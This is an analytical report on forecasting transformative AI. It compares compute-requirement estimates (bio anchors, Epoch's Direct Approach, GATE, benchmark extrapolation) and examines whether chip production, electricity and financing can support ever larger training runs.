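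Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5e26 FLOP, 500 times the lowest anchor, which is the computation a brain performs in growing up. No model has come close to making the economy grow ten times as fast, so that anchor is clearly much too low, at least with present methods.

Cotra's adjusted figure of 1e28 FLOP is harder to test, because it assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, as Epoch's data suggest, five years of progress made Grok 4's training equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020, or about 12 times her median for the lifetime anchor. With the much slower progress she assumed, a doubling every two to three years, it would be equivalent to less than 3e27 FLOP, still below that median. The faster rate is better supported, so the lifetime anchor now looks unlikely. It could still be right, because her distribution has a long upper tail and economic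 growth would lag some way behind the first capable model.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizons measure how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's H measures how much experience a model needs for each useful piece of feedback during training. Her short-horizon anchor says that a brain-sized model trained on quick feedback would be transformative, and nobody has trained one on anything close to 1e31 FLOP by 2020 standards. If anything, recent models support the anchor. Developers train them largely to predict the next token, yet they can complete tasks that take people hours. Cotra thought this kind of carry-over from short tasks to long ones was possible.

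It may soon be possible to test this anchor. Grok 4's estimated 1.2e29 is about one-eightieth of the short-horizon median. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the largest runs would pass that median in early 2027. If those runs didn't produce human-level AI, the longer horizons would become more likely, although the result wouldn't show which of them is right.

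Epoch AI's *Direct approach* criticises Cotra's model for having so many adjustable quantities that its answer covers an enormous range. The medians of her anchors run from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. Facts about biology can't narrow this range much further, because the largest uncertainties are about how machines learn.

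## Estimates of the compute required, from the performance of existing models

Forecasters can also estimate the compute required from the performance of existing AI systems. Performance rises with compute, so they can extrapolate the trend until it reaches human level. The estimate depends on which measure of performance they use and what level of it they count as human.

### The Direct Approach

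*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) extends the scaling law for predicting text. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls their method the Direct Approach. Its main assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If nobody can tell a model's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the model must be at least as good at mathematics, because any weakness would let people tell the papers apart.

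One measure of a model's performance is how much of its output a judge has to see to tell it from a human's. Suppose a grandmaster needs to watch 250 moves, on average, to tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

For text, the calculation starts with g, the avoidable part of the model's loss, which shrinks with scale. In information theory, g also measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, about whether a person or the model wrote the passage.

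An ideal judge starts undecided and adds up this evidence until the odds reach nine to one, or 90% confidence. The natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net evidence at that point is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so they need more text by a factor s, which Barnett and Besiroglu call the slowdown:

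tokens needed ≈ s × 1.76 / g

The last step links g to training compute, C. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites the scaling law that DeepMind published with its 2022 model Chinchilla in terms of compute alone. The avoidable part is:

g ≈ 514.5 / C^0.156 + 560.2 / C^0.1512

Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens, and its staff's median guess for the slowdown was 53. For a judge to need a whole paper, g must fall to:

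53 × 1.76 / 5,600 ≈ 0.017

The formula reaches that value at about 2e31 FLOP, or 40,000 times Grok 4's training compute. Training Chinchilla took about 6e23 FLOP, for which the formula gives a g of 0.24. The same judge would therefore recognise Chinchilla's writing after about 380 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

Because the exponents are so small, making the convincing passage ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute, so small uncertainties in the inputs make the estimate very uncertain. Epoch's staff estimated a slowdown of about 10 to 290 and a required passage of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens, with a 15% chance that the true value falls below each range and a 15% chance that it falls above. The middle of both ranges gives about 1e35 FLOP. If the two estimates are independent, the middle 70% of the distribution runs from roughly 1e28 to 1e42 FLOP, which is at least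 as wide as the range of Cotra's anchors.

Researchers could measure the slowdown fairly cheaply, though, unlike Cotra's horizon length. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The slowdown is the number of words they need divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Epoch had no reliable data of this kind when it made its forecast.

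### Is it really an upper bound?

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound because a system can be competent without imitating people. A Go program can beat every human while playing moves that no human would. Similarly, a language model's writing might be distinguishable from a person's because of a harmless habit, such as overusing certain phrases.

Epoch allows for this in its interactive forecast by moving every estimate closer to 1e25 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs in 2023. It reduces each estimate's distance from 1e25, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its original value, so 1e35 becomes about 1e32. Barnett's own estimate, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), is centred near 1e32, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Epoch's default settings gave a median date of 2029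 for transformative AI, though it warned that this was an extrapolation and not its authors' considered view. Barnett's personal median was 2045, partly because he expected regulation to delay it substantially.

The bound may also be too low, because g is an average over all tokens, and a single wrong line can ruin a proof however many correct sentences surround it. A judge with a slowdown of 53 in effect misses 98% of the evidence, so a paper could pass with a serious error in it. The assumption that indistinguishable output means competence is secure only with an ideal judge, which raises the requirement for a paper-length passage to about 4e42 FLOP, more than Cotra's evolution anchor.

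Research papers also leave out most of the work behind them. A model could write a convincing account of an experiment that nobody ran, and a judge who saw only the text might not notice.

The scaling law adds uncertainty, because DeepMind fitted it to general internet text. Barnett suggests adding about two orders of magnitude to allow for more complex material. The law also implies that the most efficient way to use 2e31 FLOP would be to train on more than 30 quadrillion tokens, over a thousand times the deduplicated text in Common Crawl. The 2e31 figure is therefore an upper bound only if human judges catch the errors that matter and developers can find or generate that much useful data.

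### GATE and the compute for full automation

*GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, includes an estimate of the compute needed to automate every task. Epoch takes this estimate from Cotra's report instead of the Direct Approach, so GATE is not independent evidence of how much compute is needed. The default is 10^36.5 (about 3e36) effective FLOP, and users can choose any value from 1e33 to 1e41.

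The default may also be too high for a model that starts in 2025. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts effective FLOP relative to 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year between those dates, the same requirement would be about 240 times smaller, or roughly 1e34 FLOP.

In GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. With the default settings, that share begins to rise when effective compute reaches about 3e30 FLOP, then grows by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase until it reaches 100%. Longer reasoning can replace some training. Using 100 times as much compute to run a model makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute, and longer reasoning can make up for a cut of at most about 300-fold.

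The date of full automation depends heavily on how much compute it requires. Epoch takes the largest training run at the beginning of 2025 to be 5e25 FLOP. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from there, it would reach the lowest requirement in the range in 2032, the default in 2035 and the highest in 2040.

Steady growth at that rate may be impossible at the top of the range. GATE's default settings limit future gains from algorithms to a factor of 10,000. Without longer reasoning, the lowest requirement would therefore still take 1e29 physical FLOP. By Epoch's figures, H100s costing about $100 billion could do that in a year at full speed. The highest requirement would take 1e37 physical FLOP, or 5% of all the computation that GATE's default heat limit allows on Earth in a year.

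Epoch AI's GATE model predicts that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level when Epoch released the model. This result depends partly on the basic version's assumption that an imaginary planner decides how much the world invests and knows in advance how much compute full automation will take. Real investors don't know this, which would probably make them more cautious. Epoch offers an optional setting in which the planner is uncertain too.

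### Extrapolating a test score

A simpler method is to plot models' test scores against their training compute and extend the curve. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), also from Epoch, compared models of 36 sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute and found that overall scores rose with compute along a fairly smooth S-shaped curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular tests, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. These results help predict a future model's score on a test, but they don't show which score would amount to human-level AI.

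In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) uses a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as a stand-in for AGI. He calculates that reaching this score would take about 1e25 FLOP, less than half of Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, and that 95% would take 5.6e25 FLOP. He concludes that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

Shukla converts his units correctly, but his compute figures look too low. He anchors the curve to Llama 3 70B at about 1e24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 1e25. Llama 3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the standard rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 6e24 for its 70 billion parameters. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, the model before Claude Opus 4.1, is 1.5e26. Correcting both figures would move the 90% mark to around 1e26.

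Even the corrected figure is not believable as a requirement for AGI, because Shukla's curve already puts the best models of 2025 at about 90%, and none of them could do nearly all skilled cognitive work. No MMLU-Pro scores for the leading models of 2026 had been found by October of that year. The best score on the GPQA science test had reached 94%, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

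Any test with a maximum score can't measure differences in ability beyond what is needed to reach that maximum. A pocket calculator and a professor of mathematics would both get full marks on a school arithmetic test. Similarly, two models could both score 95% on MMLU-Pro even if one needed ten times more compute to be able to run a research project and the other needed a billion times more.

The flattening of the curve is also weak evidence that progress is ending. Shukla calculates that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 1e25 FLOP, 3 at 1e26 and less than 1 beyond 1e27. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink near that limit even if models keep improving on harder work. He also fits a curve that levels off near 95%. Progress looks faster when measured by errors, since going from 90% to 95% halves them.

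### Compute as an input to research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses METR's time horizon for coding tasks, a measure with no maximum. The forecasters estimate how time horizons rise with effective compute, rather than taking a fixed compute requirement from biology. They then guess the time horizon needed for an "automated coder", a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI.

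They then adjust the trend for three possibilities. Growth in compute and other inputs may slow, which would delay the milestone. AI may speed up progress by helping with research. Each doubling of the time horizon may also become easier than the last, because a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, developers need compute for experiments as well as for training. An automated coder could write experiments much faster, but researchers would still have to wait for chips to run them. Once coding is automated, the limiting skill is therefore what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn the most from each experiment.

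The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can fully automate AI research and has research taste equal to the best human researcher's. If taste then improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, progress might speed up without more chips. Otherwise, progress slows until developers get more compute. In most of the group's simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI.

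Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose parameters for the model in December 2025 that gave a median date of late 2030 for an automated coder. His own median was later, in mid-2032, because he allowed for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. His 80% range was 2027 to 2085. He gave a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder. The group revises its forecasts often, so these figures may be out of date.

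*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 under its median settings. Davidson's model originally predicted 2040, but predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s once updated for faster growth in compute and faster algorithmic progress.

The forecasters acknowledge that many of their parameters are guesses. At the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimated for training compute, requiring a time horizon of one work-year instead of one work-month would raise the effective compute needed about 250-fold. An automated coder is also a much narrower target than human-level AI, and the forecasters call their conversion from AI research skill to general ability "very rough".

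### Why the ranges differ

| Estimate | Target | Training compute (FLOP) | Algorithms assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla | 90% on MMLU-Pro | 1e25 | Those of the models he plots |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, worked case | Text that passes for a research paper | 2e31 | 2022 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, staff guesses | Transformative AI | About 1e35 (1e28 to 1e42) | 2022 |
| Barnett's own view | Transformative AI | About 1e32 (1e29 to 1e35) | 2023 |
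| *GATE* | Every task in the economy | 3e36 (1e33 to 1e41) | 2025 in the model, 2020 in Cotra's report |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Automated coder | No fixed figure | Improve during the forecast |

Much of the difference comes from the targets, since passing a multiple-choice test is far easier than doing every job in the economy. The methods also differ in how much extra compute longer tasks require. At Whitfill and colleagues' rate, making a task 12 times longer, from a work-month to a work-year, multiplies the compute needed by about 250. In the Direct Approach, making the convincing passage 12 times longer multiplies it by about ten million. Models' ability to complete tasks has improved much faster than their loss has fallen, which favours the lower figure. But the Direct Approach requires perfect imitation over the whole passage, while a time horizon requires success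 only half the time.

These gaps look smaller when converted into years. Barnett's central estimate of 1e32 falls to about 1e31 with 2025 algorithms, which is about 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the largest runs would reach that level in early 2029 and would reach GATE's default in late 2033. If both grew by only 1.4x a year, the two dates would be almost 19 years apart.

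## Can enough chips be made?

Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if developers can keep getting more AI chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them. Production has so far grown faster than forecasters assumed in 2024. Continued growth depends on several stages of manufacturing, and the slowest stage limits total output.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but have other companies make them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly all leading AI chips pass through TSMC's factories, most of which are in Taiwan.

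TSMC builds circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers 12 inches across. Lithography machines use light to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines.

Chip makers name each generation of this process after a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a later generation, with more transistors in the same area. The leading AI chips of 2025 used the 5nm and 3nm generations, which together make up "advanced logic". Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $17,500 for a 5nm wafer and $20,000 for a 3nm one. Each wafer yields dozens of AI processors.

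SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of eight or more connected memory chips. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of this memory, about twice as much as its H200.

TSMC then packages the processor and memory stacks together in a process called CoWoS. It places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more connections than ordinary packaging. Packaging, assembly and testing take about eight weeks. If the packaging fails, TSMC may have to scrap the processor and memory too.

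The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much of each component's supply Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025, and what share of their chips' total component cost that component made up.

| Component | Main manufacturers | Share of world supply used | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC (about 90%) | About 12% | 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | 63% |
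| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | 15% |

The four designers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase and that its share of the cost rose from 52% to 63% in two years.

### How the bottleneck moved

In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited chip production more than anything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC roughly doubled that capacity during 2025, which eased the shortage. Epoch estimates that the four designers used 80–85% of the capacity after the expansion.

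Memory then became the bottleneck. Chinese companies had stockpiled it ahead of new US export controls, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. The controls ended most of those sales, which freed some supply for American designers. But the designers were making more chips and putting more memory in each one, and by the second half of 2025 they were buying almost everything the three manufacturers could produce.

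A Micron executive said in December 2025 that the mismatch between memory supply and demand was the worst in 25 years in the industry. Epoch reports that the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them. The same manufacturers supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, so the shortage has raised prices there too.

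Advanced logic is likely to be the next constraint. It has been a milder one so far because most of it goes into phones, computers and networking equipment, and AI chip designers can outbid the makers of those products. One buyer has taken most of a new process's output before, when Apple used about 90% of TSMC's 3nm production in 2023.

The pressure will grow as more AI chips move to 3nm. AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 already use it, and Nvidia's Rubin generation will too. AI chips used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, when the world produced about 1.4 million 3nm wafers. If all the AI wafers had been 3nm, they would have taken 28% of that production, and twice as many would have taken more than half. But 3nm production is growing fast, by nearly 80% in 2025, so the actual shares should be smaller.

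### Epoch's calculation for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether chip production could support the growth of training compute until 2030. At the rate it then measured, about 4x a year, the largest run would reach 2e29 FLOP. It calculated that such a run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. At their 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, they would finish in just under five months:

20 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 1.25e7 seconds = 2e29 FLOP

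If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents. By comparison, Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, many of them less powerful than an H100.

To estimate supply, Epoch assumed that TSMC and its competitors were making 100,000 to 330,000 advanced wafers a month and would increase output by 5–20% a year. At that rate they would make a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030, and Epoch expected about a fifth to go to AI chips. It expected packaging and memory to limit growth in AI chip production to 30–100% a year.

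It then estimated how much of the resulting stock a single run could use. One developer might hold 10–40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of those for training. The 80% assumes that developers should use roughly as much compute to run a model as to train it. Because training compute quadruples every year, running last year's models takes only a quarter as much compute as training this year's, which leaves about 80% of the total for training. Epoch's central estimate was that the largest run could use 26% of the world's chips, for two to nine months.

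In the median projection, about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for that run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 to 400 million chips, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. The whole world would also need 100 million chips for the smaller 2e29 FLOP run, but the match is a coincidence. If the 100 million chips available in the median projection are 26% of the stock, the whole stock would be nearly 400 million. If TSMC used all its advanced logic for AI chips until 2030, and packaging and memory kept up, the limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

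### How the assumptions compare with later data

| Input | Epoch's assumption in 2024 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity | Grows 30–100% a year | Grew about 160% in 2024 and 90% in 2025; projected to grow 40% in 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Grows 45–60% a year, from industry forecasts | Sales grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, or 94% |
| Advanced wafers | Grow 5–20% a year | Grew about 50% in 2025 |
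| AI chips' share of advanced wafers | About 20% over the period to 2030 | About 12% in 2025 |

Epoch correctly identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks, but all three inputs grew at least as fast as it assumed. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. The projection for the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000, which is ahead of TSMC's earlier plan for 60% annual growth, although the growth rate is falling.

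The memory and wafer figures are less certain. Memory makers rarely report how much HBM they produce, so the table gives sales in dollars, which also rise when prices do. Epoch AI estimates wafer production by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. If the real price has risen, that method overstates production. Epoch's counts of 3nm wafers in 2025 are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Even so, production clearly grew faster than the 20% at the top of Epoch's range.

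### The growth of the world's stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to track the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and they include chips that customers have received but not yet installed.

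The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin. Nvidia had recorded none by the end of its July quarter. Google's supply is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing capacity equaled that of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

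H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. Running AI agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips, which have improved faster. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6x. The capacity to run human-level AI, as opposed to training it, may therefore be growing faster than counts of H100-equivalents suggest.

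### AI 2027's forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. He multiplied two growth rates:

1.35 (performance for a given area of chip) × 1.65 (area of chips produced) ≈ 2.25x a year

The first rate continues a historical trend. For the second, he expected packaging and memory production to double every year but reduced the gain by a factor of 1.2, because each new generation is harder to make.

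The table compares his forecast with Epoch's estimate for 2025 and an extrapolation from that estimate. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that customers bought about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. The extrapolation assumes that annual sales keep growing 2.5x a year from that level.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Epoch's estimate, extended at 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
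| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | About 53 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | About 136 million |

On that path, the stock would reach 100 million around September 2027. Epoch thought the world would need that many in 2030 for a 2e29 FLOP run. Even if sales grew as expected through 2026 but then stayed at their end-of-year rate, the stock would reach about 100 million by the end of 2027.

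Dean expected wafer supply to become the limit after 2027 and to slow annual growth in total chip area from 65% to about 25%. He thought there was plenty of spare capacity until then, partly because TSMC's advanced lines had reportedly run at as little as 70% of capacity. Some of the recent growth in wafer production may therefore have come from filling idle lines, which can't add more growth once the lines are full.

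### New factories

Further growth requires new factories. Epoch allows four to five years to build a leading-edge factory, so one started in late 2026 would open between late 2030 and late 2031.

TSMC is investing heavily in factories in Arizona, and also in Japan and Germany. But from 2014 to 2023, its capital spending grew by about 15% a year while its wafer capacity grew by only 8% a year. Epoch AI estimated from this relationship that raising capital spending by 50% a year would increase capacity by about 27% a year.

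Growth in lithography depends on a single supplier, ASML, which has long delivery times. Memory makers also need its EUV machines, so an SK Hynix customer that pays for one may be competing with TSMC for ASML's limited production.

Some AI leaders have tried to expand production themselves. Sam Altman sought $7 trillion to do so, but more than two years later OpenAI still rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies. Elon Musk later proposed building his own chip factory. With normal lead times, a new leading-edge factory would not add to the world's supply before about 2030.

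Developers have had more success financing chips that existing manufacturers will make. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The partners completed the first $35 billion of funding in June 2026. Such deals give manufacturers more reason to expand, but in the short run they mostly determine who gets the chips.

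### How many chips the leading developers have

No AI developer has had close to 26% of the world's chips, the share Epoch assumed one training run could use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, including rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
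| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. DeepMind's and Meta's are less certain because Meta and Google, which owns DeepMind, also use chips to recommend videos and posts, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but DeepMind probably used less than half of that.

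Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of all those sold by then. Customers may take a few months to install new chips, so if only the 16 million sold by September were running, the five had 38% of those and OpenAI alone had 11%. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the rest probably goes to smaller developers, openly available models and other kinds of AI, such as image generation and recommendations.

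Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch, two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow little faster than chip production.

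Dean expected the leading company to have about 20% of the world's compute, or 20 million H100-equivalents, by the end of 2027. To reach that number, OpenAI's compute would have to grow 3.4x a year from its 2025 level, which is slower than it has been growing.

### When the largest run would outgrow the stock

The same reasoning gives a limit for a single training run. Suppose the world's stock in 2025 was 15 million H100-equivalents, and all of them worked on one run for 1e7 seconds, or 116 days, using 16-bit numbers:

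15 million × 1e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 1e7 seconds = 6e28 FLOP

The estimated 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 is less than 1% of that. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5x a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5x, the run's share doubles every year.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Whole stock for 116 days (FLOP) | Run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5e26 | 6e28 | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 2.5e27 | 1.5e29 | 1.7% |
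| 2028 | 6.3e28 | 9.4e29 | 6.7% |
| 2030 | 1.6e30 | 5.9e30 | 27% |
| 2031 | 7.8e30 | 1.5e31 | 53% |
| 2032 | 3.9e31 | 3.7e31 | 107% |

The run would reach Epoch's 26% in 2030, and in 2032 it would need more chips than exist. Between those dates, its growth would have to slow to the rate at which the chip stock grows. This would probably happen near 2030, since other developers and paying customers want chips too.

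Developers could delay the limit by a little over two years with two changes, each of which they can make only once. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the speed of the chips, and extending the run to nine months would give about 2.4 times as much computation. If the stock grew 2x a year instead of 2.5x, the run would reach 26% about a year earlier, in 2029.

Growth of 2.5x a year until 2030 would itself be difficult. If the performance of a given area of chip improves 1.35x a year, as Dean assumes, the area of chips produced has to grow about 1.85x a year, or 22-fold in five years. AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, so by 2030 they would need 2.6 times as many advanced wafers as were made for all uses in 2025. If wafer production grew 20% a year, the top of Epoch's 2024 range, it would be 2.5 times as large by 2030, slightly less than AI chips alone would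 need. If it grew 27% a year, AI chips would need about four fifths of it. Production would have to keep growing at roughly its 2025 rate of 50% a year to leave most of the wafers for phones, computers and everything else.

Connecting enough chips also becomes harder. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch passes through the model's layers in order. The chips exchange results at every layer, which takes time no matter how many chips there are. Larger batches mean fewer of them to process, but beyond a certain size, the model learns little more from a larger batch. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would limit a training run on 2024 hardware to between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. The path in the table would enter that range soon after 2030.

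### What the supply would be enough for

Epoch's median projection for a training run in 2030 is 9e29 FLOP, 1,800 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, that run would be equivalent to about 2e32 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. This is about 20 times Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI, adjusted to 2025, but only about a fiftieth of *GATE*'s default requirement for full automation, even if that requirement assumes 2020 algorithms and has since fallen to 1e34 FLOP.

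The number of human-level systems the chips could run depends even more on the estimate used for the brain. A stock of 100 million H100-equivalents, running at its rated 16-bit speed, could run about 100 million such systems if Carlsmith's figure is right, but only 100 to 1,000 if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's is.

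## Can the electricity and the money be found?

In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to limit training runs before chip production did. By late 2026, investors were also worried about money, because the largest technology companies were spending about as much on data centres as their businesses brought in.

### The power a 2030 run would need

Epoch AI started its estimate from Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but supporting hardware and cooling raise that to about 1,700 watts per chip, so Meta's 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would be about 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected three changes to reduce the power it needed:

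4 (more efficient chips) × 2 (8-bit arithmetic) × 3 (longer runs) = 24

Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). The US could generate that much, since its power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023. But all US data centres together used only about 20 GW, and even an aluminium smelter rarely draws much more than 1 GW.

The estimate depends heavily on the length of the run. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same calculation would give about 17 GW. Developers have a reason to keep runs short, because methods improve so quickly that a model may be out of date after many months of training. Epoch AI allowed for this in a later study with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry. They expected runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, and concluded that the power used by the largest run would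 grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year, from just over 100 MW to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030.

PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch's finding that the speed of the largest AI supercomputers had grown 2.5x a year since 2019, while their power needs and hardware costs had doubled every year. If those trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

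### What builders have managed so far

According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres now draw about 1 GW, enough for roughly a million US homes. One of them, New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held the record for computing capacity earlier in 2026. Epoch AI put its power at 1.1 GW, its cost at $35 billion and its computing capacity at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The two rates imply that this efficiency improves by about 40% a year.

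Growth in the computing capacity of the largest sites may soon slow. Epoch AI lists Meta's Hyperion as the largest site due by January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about 3.4 times as many as Colossus 2 had in mid-2026. At that rate, capacity doubles every ten months instead of every seven, though companies may still announce or enlarge other sites.

A 72-day training run on the whole of Hyperion, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, would perform about 9e27 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run in early 2028 will be about three times that size. Hyperion could support a run that large by using 8-bit numbers and training for three times as long, but the trend would exceed even that longer run's compute about five months later.

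### Getting the electricity

Power stations and transmission lines usually take longer to build than data centres. Before connecting a large site, a utility must check that its lines and substations can carry the load. A site with a finished connection is therefore valuable. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its supplier Fluidstack work with several developers that already control such sites, so they can build at five places at once.

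Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity. Searches up to late November found no national figure for how long data centres waited for grid connections in 2026.

A company can reduce its dependence on the grid by generating its own power or buying it from a neighbouring plant. Amazon, for example, signed a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities objected that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs. Few existing plants are large enough for a 6 GW run. The largest in the United States, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and the output of most large plants is already committed to other customers.

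New power plants would be affordable. Epoch AI estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that a developer could have new gas or solar plants running within three to five years. That timeline now looks optimistic for gas, given the six-year waits for large turbines.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, each with its own power supply. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data. The sites then combine their corrections to the parameters so that the copies stay identical. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses.

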